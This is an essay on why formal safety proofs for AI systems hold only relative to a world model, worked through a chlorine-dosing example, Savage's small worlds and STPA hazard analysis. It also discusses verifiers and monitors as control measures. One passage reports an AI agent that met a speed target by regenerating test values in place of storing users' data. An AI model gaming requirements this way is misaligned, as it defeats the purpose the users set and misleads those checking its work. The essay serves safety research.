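# Small-world models and the boundary of the world model in AI safety proofs

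## What does a safety proof assume about the world outside its model?

A safety proof for an AI system is a mathematical argument that the system will not cause some stated kind of harm. The idea comes from formal verification, a branch of computer science in which researchers have looked since the 1960s for ways to prove that programs behave as specified. A proof requires exactly defined objects, so whoever wants one must first write a simplified mathematical description, or model, of the AI system's surroundings. The model leaves out most of the world. A model for a warehouse robot might contain the robot's speed and the positions of the shelves. It might omit the colour of the walls, which is probably harmless, but it might also omit the habits of the night cleaner, which probably affect whether the robot is safe.

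The *model boundary* separates what such a description represents from what it leaves out, and an *outside variable* is any quantity left out. The value of a safety proof depends largely on whether anyone can show, in advance and on principled grounds, that the outside variables will not matter.

### Safe relative to a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* is a formal statement, in terms of the world model's variables, of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* is a program or procedure that checks whether the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit. An output reaches the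 world only after the verifier has passed it. The check doesn't depend on how developers trained the AI system or whether anyone can interpret its internals.

Safety proofs include a world model because people care about outcomes. The model lets a verifier prove facts about what a program's outputs do ("the water never becomes unsafe"), rather than only about its inputs and outputs ("the program never orders a dose above 2").

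In the formal definition, a world model is a function that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the AI system's rule for choosing actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or bounds that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range. These are all mathematical objects, separate from the actual world. "Proved safe relative to a model" therefore means that if the world behaves in one of the ways the model allows, the specified harm will not occur, or will occur with at most a stated probability. The proof gives no evidence that the world does behave in one of those ways.

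In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argues that a correctness proof relates a program to a model, and that there was no theory of how the model relates to the world. His example comes from missile defence. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar was reflecting off the rising moon. Officers held back because they judged an attack implausible, given that the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. Smith argues that a correctness proof for the software would not have prevented the alarm, because the designers' model did not include the moon.

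Newer systems have the same structure. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a program that learns the rules of small puzzle environments and proves, in the proof-checking language Lean, which goals a player can and cannot reach. The proofs hold under the learned rules, and only more play can test whether those rules match the puzzle. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), the world model is itself a verified program, so an agent that plans with it accumulates no error from the dynamics. Any remaining error comes from the specification or from perception, the step that turns the world into symbols. Critics of guaranteed safe AI cite the gap between model and world as an objection, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the framework, concedes that the guarantees concern a model.

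The assumptions behind a safety proof matter more as proofs become easier to produce. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on this agenda since 2024. In May 2026, its programme director, Ammann, reported in *Safeguarded AI* moving £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools, partly because AI had advanced faster than the programme expected. As proof search scales up, she expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which no proof checker can validate.

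### What a model may get wrong without harm

A world model can be vague and still support a valid guarantee, and three terms from formal methods explain how.

*Soundness* means that everything the model implies is true, whereas completeness means that everything true follows from the model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives temperature as an example. If a model implies only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees, it is sound on that point as long as the temperature does stay below 50, whether the thermometer reads 12 or 49.

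The usual way to get soundness is *overapproximation*, which means using a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and usually more. Suppose a car on a certain road always stops within 40 metres, and a planner's model allows for stopping distances of up to 60. If the planner proves that no collision occurs in the model, none occurs on the real road, because the proof covers every real stop. The extra behaviours can make it harder to prove that something never happens, but they cannot make a false claim provable.

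*Nondeterminism* means specifying a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, so the proof must hold for all of them. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb may step out or stay put. A nondeterministic model includes both possibilities, so a car that is safe relative to the model is safe in either case. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this treatment for human beings, whom nobody can model both accurately and legibly.

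### A water plant

Ammann's list of possible applications includes water and wastewater operations, and a very small plant is enough to see all of this at work. An AI system sets the dose of chlorine. Write x(t) for the concentration of chlorine in the pipes at step t, in milligrams per litre. Half the chlorine survives from one step to the next, the dose u adds to it, and a disturbance w(t) stands for everything else that raises or lowers the level:

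x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u + w(t), with u = 0.5 and w(t) between −0.3 and 0.3.

The specification requires x to stay between 0.2 and 4.0. The upper bound is the legal limit for chlorine in the Illinois General Assembly's *Maximum Residual Disinfectant Levels (MRDLs)*, a state rule derived from the federal one, but the EPA (2015), the US environmental regulator, lets water systems exceed it for as long as protecting public health requires. The lower bound is an assumption of this example and represents the least chlorine that still controls microbes.

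The proof takes three lines. Suppose x(t) lies between 0.4 and 1.6.

- Half of it lies between 0.2 and 0.8.
- Adding the dose of 0.5 gives a value between 0.7 and 1.3.
- The disturbance moves that by at most 0.3 either way, so x(t+1) lies between 0.4 and 1.6.

The level is back in the interval it started from, so the same argument applies to every later step. Once the chlorine level is between 0.4 and 1.6, it never leaves that range, which is well inside the safe band. The guarantee's *horizon*, the length of time it covers, is unlimited.

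The disturbance is nondeterministic, so the proof covers every sequence of values within the bounds, including one chosen by an adversary. If the real disturbance only ranges from −0.2 to 0.1, the model overapproximates it and the conclusion still holds. But underestimating the bound by a little over 0.1 is enough to lose the guarantee, even though the safe band is wide. With a general bound W in place of 0.3, the chlorine stays between 1 − 2W and 1 + 2W. The top of this interval reaches the upper limit of 4.0 only when W is 1.5, but the bottom reaches the lower limit of 0.2 when W is 0.4.

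Fixing the dose at 0.5 keeps the arithmetic short, but the verifier could allow a range of doses. If the current level is in the safe band, any dose between 0.4 and 1.7 keeps the next level there too, for every disturbance within its bounds. The AI system could choose any of these doses for any reason, and the verifier would accept it.

### The criterion that names the boundary

In Definition 3.1, Dalrymple and colleagues address where the bound of 0.3 comes from and why the model contains only chlorine. They set three criteria for a guaranteed safe system. The specification must encode society's risk criteria, and the verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee relative to the world model. The third criterion concerns the boundary of the world model, which should cover "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that are "relevant to the safety specification",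 and should overapproximate them conservatively if feasible.

This demand is sensible, and the paper expressly says that it does not require a complete model of the world. The plant's engineers may ignore the colour of the pump house, since no specification about chlorine depends on it. But they can apply the criterion only if they already know which effects are relevant. Dead leaves in the river upstream, for example, are relevant if they can shift the chlorine by more than the model allows. To find that out, an engineer needs at least a rough account of how leaves affect chlorine, and that account is a larger model that includes leaves. The instruction to overapproximate has the same problem. Widening the disturbance from 0.3 to 0.35 is a conservative way to treat an effect whose size the engineers roughly know, but they cannot tell how much widening is enough for an effect that nobody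 has thought of.

The verifier cannot establish that the environment model matches the real world. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, call the difference between the two the "model gap". They argue that no one can certify the gap closed by reasoning inside the model, because that claim concerns what the model omits. Adding detail moves the model's boundary and raises the same question about the new one. They make an exception for closed domains. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has a finite list of inputs and fixed logical rules, so a model can cover everything relevant to its sums, although heat and power consumption still lie outside it. The formal version of Definition 3.1 has no counterpart to the third criterion, so any function of the right type counts as a world model, even one that describes no real plant.

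Dalrymple and colleagues offer ways to handle a model that may be wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to 37 percent after a thousand steps, or about six weeks of hourly dosing. The formula accounts for compounding error, but somebody has to supply ε, which is itself a claim about the variables outside the model. The paper also ranks world models by the safety they would give, from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 3, human experts audit the whole model, so they judge what is relevant. A Level 4 model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical law, meaning roughly that it permits whatever the physics permits. Level 5 removes the boundary by dispensing with a world model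 and requiring the specification to hold in all possible worlds. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that such rigour can extend to social phenomena.

Their most general reply is that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. It does so for the beliefs somebody wrote down, such as the bound of 0.3, but usually not for the beliefs behind its omissions.

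### How the proof can hold while people come to harm

**An omitted influence** is an outside variable that changes the modelled ones. Suppose a storm washes leaves and soil into the river, and the chlorine reacts with them. For two steps the disturbance is −0.6, twice what the model allows. Chlorine falls from 1.0 to 0.4 and then to 0.1, which is below the safe floor, so microbes can survive to the tap. The theorem is still true, but its premise that disturbances stay within 0.3 has failed. The moon over Thule was also an omitted influence. Omissions like these show up in measurements. From a level of 1.0, the model allows a next level between 0.7 and 1.3, so a reading of 0.4 contradicts it while the water is still safe. Dalrymple and colleagues want monitors that detect such contradictions and hand control to a backup system, which in this example would have one step to act before the water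 became unsafe.

**A feedback path** is a route by which the AI system's output changes an outside variable that then changes modelled ones. For example, chlorinated water reacts with the walls of iron pipes, and the altered walls then take up chlorine. Suppose that after months of dosing the walls remove an extra 0.15 at each step. If the ordinary disturbance sits at −0.3, the level now settles at 0.1 instead of 0.4. The walls affect the chlorine just as the leaves do, but the AI system's own doses altered the walls. This undermines the usual evidence for a bound, because the engineers may have measured the disturbance correctly for years under the old dosing regime, and the new regime can make their record obsolete. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely. Other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively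 around them, so the million miles no longer support the safety estimate.

**An omitted harm** is an outside variable that the AI system's output affects and that matters in itself but is absent from the specification. Suppose the treated water dissolves lead from old pipes. The lead has no noticeable effect on the chlorine, which stays between 0.4 and 1.6 at every step, as the theorem requires. Every chlorine reading agrees with the model, so the monitor reports nothing while people drink the lead. The proof's premise and conclusion are both true. The third criterion doesn't rule this case out, because it covers only effects relevant to the specification, and lead is irrelevant to a specification about chlorine. A better model of the plant wouldn't help either, since the verifier would pass the same doses even if a Level 4 model tracked every atom of lead in the town.

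Disinfection by-products such as bromate and chlorite are another candidate besides lead. The eCFR's *Maximum contaminant levels for disinfection byproducts*, part of the US federal code, sets separate limits for them, and a plant can meet the chlorine limit while exceeding one of these.

Two recent papers draw the same division under other names. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, split the step from proof to world into *fidelity*, which requires that the recorded state remain a valid description of the world, and *adequacy*, which requires that a world fitting a compliant record be safe. Leaves and pipe walls break fidelity, while lead breaks only adequacy. Krentsel and colleagues distinguish the model gap from a "requirement gap" between the written requirements and what people want, and they describe a case with both. An AI agent assigned to speed up a data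 storage program achieved a sixfold gain by making the program regenerate the predictable test values on demand instead of storing them. More realistic test values would have narrowed the model gap, but the requirements would still have lacked a rule that the program must keep its users' data.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, attributes nearly all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements. If she is even roughly right, omitted harms deserve at least as much attention as omitted influences, and they need their own test. A criterion for influences and feedback paths includes an outside variable only if it can affect the chlorine. Lead can't, so an engineer who applied that criterion correctly would leave lead out of the model.

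## When can a small model stand in for the whole world?

Decision theorists faced the boundary problem long before anyone wrote a world model for an AI system. A theory of rational choice needs a list of what might happen, and any list short enough to use leaves most things out. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the American statistician Leonard Savage (1972) asked when a person reasoning about a simplified world would make the same choice as if she had considered the whole world. He found an exact condition but admitted that he didn't see how anyone could check it.

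### States, acts and consequences

In Savage's theory, a *state* is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person deciding, and an *act* assigns a consequence to each state. In his example, a man is finishing an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and he must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

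| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg lost | five-egg omelette |

Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy seven postulates, she chooses as if she assigned a probability to every event and a number, called a *utility*, to every consequence, and always picked the act with the highest average utility. Savage derives the probabilities from these preferences. For example, if she would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry, she thinks rain is more likely.

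The table assumes that one rotten egg ruins an omelette. If the cook isn't sure of that, Savage would split each of the egg's two states, good and rotten, according to whether one rotten egg ruins an omelette, making four states. The same method works for any other doubt, but each split enlarges the world. At the limit, a person would choose a single plan for his whole life in light of every possible history of the universe. Savage uses this "grand decision" as an idealisation but thinks it ridiculous in practice, since nobody can plan even a picnic that way. People therefore work in *small worlds*. Savage could give no general criterion for choosing them and suspected that the choice rests on judgement and experience.

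For Savage, shrinking a world means merging its states. If one egg in a dozen is brown and only that egg matters, two states are enough, good and rotten. Each stands for 2,048 states of the full dozen, one for every combination of the other eleven eggs, so the smaller world still covers every possibility in less detail. Dropping states outright is a separate operation, which Savage mentions only for states that the person regards as virtually impossible. The chlorine model of the water plant both merges and drops states. It merges every cause of a 0.2 drop into one value of the disturbance, which only loses detail. But it also leaves out every state in which the disturbance takes away 0.6, including the leaf storm.

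### Why every consequence is a gamble

A small world describes consequences, as well as states, in less detail. Savage imagines a man called Jones choosing between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. In Jones's small world these are three certain outcomes, but having the convertible is a gamble on things that the small world leaves out. The convertible is only worth having if Jones gets the long holiday in a warm place that he is hoping for, and he would regret buying either car if someone in his family fell ill and he needed the money.

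The formal construction divides the set S of all grand-world states into non-overlapping sets, called small-world states. A small-world consequence is a grand-world act, meaning a function that assigns a value to every state in S. A small-world act assigns one such consequence to each small-world state. If the grand-world state is s, the act yields the consequence assigned to the small-world state containing s, and the person gets that consequence's value at s.

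At the water plant, "chlorine between 0.2 and 4.0" is a small-world consequence. The specification treats it as one acceptable outcome, but in the grand world it is a gamble, because everything else in the water, including the amount of lead, can vary. So the model can represent a consequence correctly and still omit a harm that may come with it.

### Right bets, wrong probabilities

Savage calls a small world a *microcosm* if it satisfies his seven postulates and its probabilities and utilities agree with those of the grand world. This means that each small-world event has the same probability as the set of grand-world states it stands for, and the utility of each small-world consequence equals its expected value in the grand world. A *pseudo-microcosm* only has to satisfy the postulates. Savage found, to his surprise, that its utilities always agree with the grand world's anyway, but its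 probabilities can be wrong.

Suppose that exactly one of two events, A and B, will occur, and that each has probability 1/2. A prize is worth 2 if A occurs and 1 if B does, and losing is worth 0 in both cases. A bet that pays the prize if A occurs is then worth 1/2 × 2 = 1, and the same bet on B is worth 1/2. In the small world, however, the prize is one thing with one value, its average of 1.5. A lottery ticket that wins the prize with probability p, in a draw unrelated to A and B, is worth 1.5p. So the person is indifferent between the bet on A and a ticket with a 2/3 chance, and between the bet on B and a ticket with a 1/3 chance. In general, the probability that her choices reveal is

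Q(A) = P(A)·v(A) / [P(A)·v(A) + P(B)·v(B)],

where P is the real probability and v is how much better winning is than losing when that event occurs. Here it gives 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

Nothing inside the small world shows the error, because the revealed probabilities add up to 1 and her bets match those of someone who values the prize equally in both cases and believes that A has a probability of 2/3. More bets on the same prize can't distinguish the two people. The problem remains in Savage's own version, which spreads the events over a continuum so that all seven postulates hold exactly.

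She still bets well, because the wrong probabilities, combined with the small-world utilities, rank every small-world act just as the grand world would. The error matters when somebody uses the small world's figure of 2/3 as the probability of A, and a specification that bounds the chance of a disaster needs a probability of this sort. Suppose the water company wants to know how likely the plant is to lose control of its chlorine this year, and infers the answer from the odds at which an experienced operator would bet. She believes the chance is 1 in 1,000. But prize money would be worth only a tenth as much to her in a year when she was dealing with an outbreak, so the company would infer a chance of about 1 in 10,000 from her bets. The plant would then meet a specification with a limit of 1 in 5,000, although the operator believes the risk is five times that limit.

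Engineers who take their probabilities from failure records avoid this mistake. But the records for rare disasters are short, so engineers also have to rely on judgement.

### A condition that nobody can check

A pseudo-microcosm is a true microcosm if and only if the difference in value between any two consequences has the same average within every small-world event as it does overall. The prize fails this test because winning is worth 2 more than losing if A occurs, 1 more if B occurs, and 1.5 more on average. Numbered balls from a lottery drum pass because the number on a ball normally doesn't affect what a car is worth to the winner.

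Outside such cases, checking the condition requires the grand-world values that the small world was supposed to make unnecessary. Savage conceded that the condition seems "incapable of verification without taking the grand world much too seriously". Two consequences whose values never varied across the grand world would be enough to settle whether the condition holds, but he had already argued that people never face such consequences. He felt that the danger of being misled by a pseudo-microcosm was remote, but still saw the lack of a usable criterion as a reason for caution.

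His postulates can't replace the missing check, because they test whether a person's preferences are consistent, and the operator's preferences are consistent. He also argued that almost any small world will satisfy the postulates after a modest enlargement.

In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) gives up the idea that small worlds are pieces of a grand one and argues that people construct them. He treats an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy that compares the decision at hand with a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The analogy may not be convincing, and sometimes another kind of argument is better. According to Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, Shafer called the grand world "an outrageous fiction". Drechsler adds that any model has to abstract from something, but there is no principled reason to leave a given aspect of the world out of the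 grand world, since any aspect could become relevant to some decision.

Shafer's view makes the microcosm question easier to discuss but doesn't give an exact answer. A game of chance has a fixed list of outcomes, and the bets don't change the odds. Routine pump failures resemble such a game fairly well, but the iron pipes resemble it badly because they change as the AI system doses them, so the system's own actions affect the odds.

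Another way to do without the grand world is to model a person who suspects that her list of possible states is incomplete. Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, has her compare a consequence with an act that delivers it in every state she can think of. On the standard reading of Savage's theory, the two are equally good. In Modica's theory, they usually differ because something unlisted may intervene, so she prefers a good consequence to the act but prefers the act to a bad consequence. The act keeps a fraction of the consequence's value, between 0 and 1, which is closer to 1 the more she trusts her model. An engineer with such preferences would value a proof of safe water below safe water itself. But the size of her discount reflects her trust in her model of the river, which may differ greatly from the model's accuracy.

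### What merging states does to a safety limit

Suppose a specification limits the chance that the plant delivers unsafe water. Merging states does little harm to such a limit. If each merged outcome gets the average value of its parts, expected utility is the same at every level of detail. The chance of unsafe water is also an expected value, because it equals the average score when unsafe outcomes score 1 and safe outcomes score 0. The averages still have to be correct for merged outcomes that include both safe and unsafe cases.

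Other ways of scoring risk lack this stability. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, examine the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a theory meant to make room for people who particularly dislike risk. In the version they use, the score of a gamble is its worst outcome plus each step up to a better one, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. A gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 scores

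0 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9.

Now merge the outcomes 0 and 1 into one. By the same rule the merged outcome is worth (1/2)² = 1/4, and the gamble scores

1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9.

The gamble is the same and only its description has changed. Ordinary expected utility gives 1 both times.

Rankings can also change. One example is a choice between a certain million dollars and a gamble with a 1 percent chance of nothing, an 89 percent chance of a million and a 10 percent chance of five million. On the usual small-world description, the risk-weighted rule favours the certain million, by 1 to 0.9901. Thoma and Weisberg then add the possibility that life turns out somewhat better or worse than expected after each prize, as it would in the grand world. The rule now favours the gamble, by 0.900 to 0.887, because even the "certain" million is risky. They could restore the original preference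 only with settings they consider implausible, such as near-certainty that ordinary bad luck will never cancel out a million dollars.

Their result matters for specifications that limit how bad the worst cases are, but not for those that only limit the probability of disaster. Suppose the harm is 100 on one day in a thousand and zero on the rest. If the model merges each bad day with nine harmless ones, it gives ten days in a thousand an average harm of 10. The average harm over the worst thousandth of days then falls from 100 to 10, although nothing at the plant has changed.

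### What missing states do to it

Missing states are a more serious problem than coarse ones for a limit on rare disasters, since a disaster is more likely to come as a surprise if nobody listed its cause. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, illustrates the difference with a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. The planner's states are coarse if he thinks of a tsunami but doesn't distinguish the directions it might come from. They are *non-exhaustive* if he doesn't think of a tsunami at all.

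Dietrich extends Savage's theorem to people whose lists of outcomes and states change, and derives three rules for revising their utilities and probabilities. The utilities of outcomes that stay on the list keep their relative spacing, the probabilities of events that stay on it keep their ratios to one another, and enough probabilities never change, because they reflect objective risk. The ratio rule is the important one for a safety limit, because it determines how the remaining probability is divided among the old states but not how much a new state gets. Suppose the engineers put the chance of unsafe water in a given month at 1 in 10,000. Then someone thinks of leaf storms. The engineers give storms a chance of 1 in 100 and expect every storm to make the water unsafe. Scaling all the old probabilities down by 1 percent follows the rule, but the chance of unsafe water rises about a hundredfold.

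The same rule also lets the probability of an event depend on how it is described. In Dietrich's example, someone who considers separately whether each of two countries will attack the other may find both attacks unlikely, while someone who thinks only of "war", without considering how it could start, may find it likely. Dietrich also defines a stricter rule that forbids this. Without that rule, an estimate for a rare disaster can depend on whether the model lists the disaster as one event or as several unlikely ways it could happen.

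Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, concludes that Savage's theory holds only in small worlds, much as Euclid's geometry fails for large triangles on a round earth. Savage's postulates require beliefs to be consistent but not accurate. On Binmore's reading, a person arrives at her probabilities by imagining every piece of evidence she might receive, asking what she would then believe, and adjusting these beliefs until they are consistent. She can do that only if she can survey all the possible evidence in advance. Binmore quotes Savage as calling the theory's use outside a small world "preposterous", although in that passage Savage is criticizing the attempt to plan a whole life at once.

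Binmore proposes that, just after an unforeseen event, we keep the old probabilities for the old events and give each new event a range of probabilities. The bottom of the range is the probability of the largest old event that guarantees the new one, and the top is the probability of the smallest old event that contains it. For example, suppose an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in unknown proportion. If only "red" and "not red" have probabilities, the chance of white lies between 0 and 2/3.

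A limit on the chance of disaster has to be checked against the top of the range. Suppose the engineers learn that a factory upstream could spill a chemical into the river, and that this could happen in any of the states they had modelled. The smallest old event that contains a spill is then the whole list of states, so the chance of a spill lies between 0 and 1. That range is correct, but it is too wide for any specification to pass. Binmore evaluates gambles with an average of the two ends, which would give a single figure here but add no information about the factory.

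### Treating whatever is unlisted as false

A proof about the plant avoids this problem by assuming that the list is complete. Database theory calls this the *closed-world assumption*, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter described in 1978. It treats any basic fact that a database doesn't imply as false. For example, if a timetable lists flights from Leeds to Oslo at nine and at five, a traveller concludes that there is no flight at noon, though nothing in the timetable rules one out. Under an *open-world assumption*, she could conclude only that she doesn't know. The closed-world assumption is convenient because a timetable can't list every flight that doesn't exist. Meaningness' *The probability of green cheese*, an essay on the limits of probability, compares this to using small worlds, because in both cases people pretend that their list is complete and proceed.

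Reiter's rule fails on statements containing "or". Suppose the airport announces that Flight 12 will go to Oslo or to Bergen. The database doesn't imply that the flight will go to Oslo, so the rule adds that it won't, and it does the same for Bergen. Together, these additions contradict the announcement. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the database also implies that Flight 12 will go to Rome. Likewise, if a world model contained inconsistent assumptions, a safety proof would exist for any specification.

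The verifier at the water plant makes the timetable inference by assuming that unlisted disturbances, such as leaf storms, don't happen. Since no listed disturbance can bring the chlorine down to 0.1, it certifies that the level never gets there. The verifier handles "or" better than Reiter's rule does, because a nondeterministic model keeps both alternatives. If one of two valves has stuck and nobody knows which, the proof has to cover both cases. But the model contains only the alternatives someone wrote down, so if nobody included the case in which both valves stick, the proof treats it as impossible. Overapproximation adds more possible behaviours to the model, but the proof still assumes that anything outside the model doesn't happen.

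A fully open-world verifier would be useless because it would have to allow for any unlisted change. The chlorine could fall from 1.0 to 0.1 at any step, so the verifier could not prove any safety claim. Even proving that a closed valve stays closed requires assuming that nothing unlisted opens it. In AI, the difficulty of stating such assumptions in general is known as the frame problem.

As a compromise, Meaningness suggests adding one more outcome, "something else happens", and estimating its probability. A cautious engineer would count that whole outcome as disaster. If the modelled chance of unsafe water is 1 in 10,000 and she gives "something else" 1 in 100, her total chance of disaster is about 1 in 100. Nearly all of that comes from her estimate for "something else", so a better proof about the modelled part would hardly change it.

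The traveller's inference is safer than the verifier's because airlines use the timetable to sell and run scheduled flights, which keeps it close to complete. The plant's engineers can arrange something similar for the dose by fitting a single chlorine inlet that only the AI system can open, but they don't have that control over what enters the river upstream.

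## How do safety engineers decide what is inside the system?

*Hazard analysis* is the practice of working out how a system could cause harm, ideally before it runs. Analysts can't examine the whole world, so they draw a *system boundary* between the system they are responsible for and its environment. This boundary often separates what engineers control from what they don't. At the water plant, engineers control the chlorine inlet but not the river, so the river is outside the system. The system boundary need not match the model boundary. The plant's model includes the river as part of the disturbance but leaves out the dosing pump's power supply, which is inside the system.

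System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) has an explicit rule for drawing the system boundary. Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who blames most software accidents on unsafe requirements, developed the method. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes it in four steps.

### What the designers can control

The analysis starts with *losses*, which can involve anything stakeholders value, such as lives, property, a clean environment or a company's reputation. Analysts ask the stakeholders what they value and turn each answer into a loss to prevent. If they exclude a loss, they should record that decision.

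Still in the first step, the analysts draw the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts "over which the system designers have some control". The analysts then list *hazards*, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss under some set of worst-case environmental conditions. At a nuclear power plant, for example, deaths may depend on a release of radioactive material, the distance to the nearest city and the wind. The engineers can't control the wind and perhaps not the city's location, so they treat the release as the hazard and assume that the wind blows towards the city.

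STPA draws the system boundary around what the designers control, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues ask what is causally relevant when deciding what belongs in a world model. The wind is relevant to the deaths but falls outside the STPA system because the designers don't control it, while the colour of the pump house could fall inside even though it is irrelevant to the chlorine. The STPA rule is easier to apply because engineers usually know what they control, even when they have no theory of how leaves affect chlorine. Analysts using STPA are also more cautious about what they leave out. They assume that the wind is as bad as it could be, whereas the proof about chlorine assumes that leaf storms don't happen.

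But the definition still depends on judging what is relevant, because it uses the words "worst-case". To assume the worst about the wind, an analyst has to know that wind carries radioactive material. Leaves will be missing from the worst case if nobody has thought of them. The definition also needs a limit, since an aircraft in flight will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas therefore count as hazards only states that the designers never want to occur, which excludes flying itself.

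### STPA at the water plant

In the second step, analysts draw the *control structure*, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between parts of the system. At the plant, the company sets targets for an operator, who supervises the AI system, which sends doses to the pump. A sensor reports the chlorine level. Each controller has a *process model*, meaning its beliefs about the thing it controls. If the AI system plans with the chlorine equation, that equation is its process model. The diagram usually omits purely physical relationships, such as fire spreading between components, so it would probably have no arrow for the reaction between chlorine and the pipe walls.

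The third step is to look for *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas list four ways this can happen.

| How the command is unsafe | Example at the plant |
|---|---|
| Not given | The AI system doesn't raise the dose during the leaf storm, and the chlorine falls to 0.1 |
| Given | The AI system doses 2.0 when the chlorine is already at 4.0, and the level can reach 4.3 |
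| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The AI system raises the dose only after the chlorine has fallen to 0.1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The AI system returns to a dose of 0.5 while leaves are still using up chlorine |

They describe these categories as provably complete. That claim covers the ways a command can go wrong, but not the contexts in which it might go wrong. Leaves appear in the table because the engineers already know about them. An analyst who had never thought of leaves could fill in all four rows for an ordinary river.

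In the fourth step, analysts work backwards to *loss scenarios*, which explain why the unsafe action might occur. For example, the AI system might keep the dose at 0.5 during a storm because its process model contains no leaves and no instrument measures what is in the river. One standard prompt is to look for missing feedback that a controller needs, so a good analyst might well recommend a sensor upstream. A verifier couldn't make that recommendation, because it takes the world model as given. Analysts also consider safe commands that fail to have their intended effect. The prompts for these include gradual changes in the controlled process, which might lead analysts to the iron pipes even though the diagram has no arrow for the reaction.

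*A Systems Approach to Identifying Hazards in the Management of Stream Buffers* applies STPA to protecting drinking water and adds a search for warning signs. The search includes sensors and people outside the system's scope. For example, an operator can use someone else's river gauge even with no control over the river.

An AI system complicates the analysis because nobody wrote its decision rule line by line. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy from rewards. The method's steps map clearly onto the engineered components of a traditional system, but they have to be reinterpreted for a neural network, whose behaviour is learned. The boundary rule still places the network inside the system because its designers have some control over it, but they may be unable to predict which contexts will make its commands unsafe.

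### Does listing losses bring the lead into view?

The company's list of losses would almost certainly include injury to people who drink the water. Lead poisoning is such an injury, so it falls within the scope of the analysis. This is better than starting from a specification about chlorine, which excludes lead before anyone considers it.

The analysts still have to get from "injury" to a hazard such as "the plant sends out water that dissolves lead", which requires someone who knows the chemistry of old pipes. Once somebody raises the possibility, the definition of a hazard makes it hard to dismiss. If householders own the lead pipes, STPA's rule would put the pipes outside the system. But whether the water dissolves lead depends partly on how the plant treats it, and the worst-case environment is a town full of lead pipes. The engineers would therefore have to add a limit on how readily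 the water dissolves lead, and the verifier could check doses against that limit if the world model included the relevant chemistry.

The order in which analysts define the system's boundary and its losses probably matters. VTT, a Finnish research organisation, puts scope and boundary first in its 2023 report on STPA. Analysts who begin by defining their system as "chlorine dosing" may think only of losses that involve chlorine. They can go back and revise, as Leveson and Thomas recommend, but they need a reason to do so.

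The losses don't have to be physical. *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA to check AI systems against ethical requirements, gives loss of fairness as an example alongside loss of assets and reputation.

### What older methods exclude by construction

*Fault tree analysis* dates from the early 1960s, when Bell Laboratories developed it for the Minuteman missile. Analysts put one undesired event at the top of a diagram and work down through its possible causes, joining them with "and" and "or". For the event "chlorine below 0.2", the branches might include a broken pump, or a faulty sensor together with an inattentive operator. Lead can't appear in this tree because it doesn't lower the chlorine. Analysts would have to draw a separate tree for lead, which they can do only if they have already thought of it.

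*Failure modes and effects analysis*, or FMEA, works in the opposite direction. Analysts take each component, list the ways it can fail and trace the effects upwards. They often multiply scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection to decide which failures to tackle first. The method leaves out harm that occurs while every component works. When the treated water dissolves lead, the pump, the sensor and the AI system may all be doing what their designers intended.

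A *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, is common in the chemical industry. A team goes through a design and asks what would happen if some quantity deviated from its intended value, such as no flow or too much pressure. A HAZOP can catch problems that involve no broken part, but it misses harm that occurs when every quantity is as the design intends. If the design specifies only chlorine and flow, for example, the lead involves no deviation.

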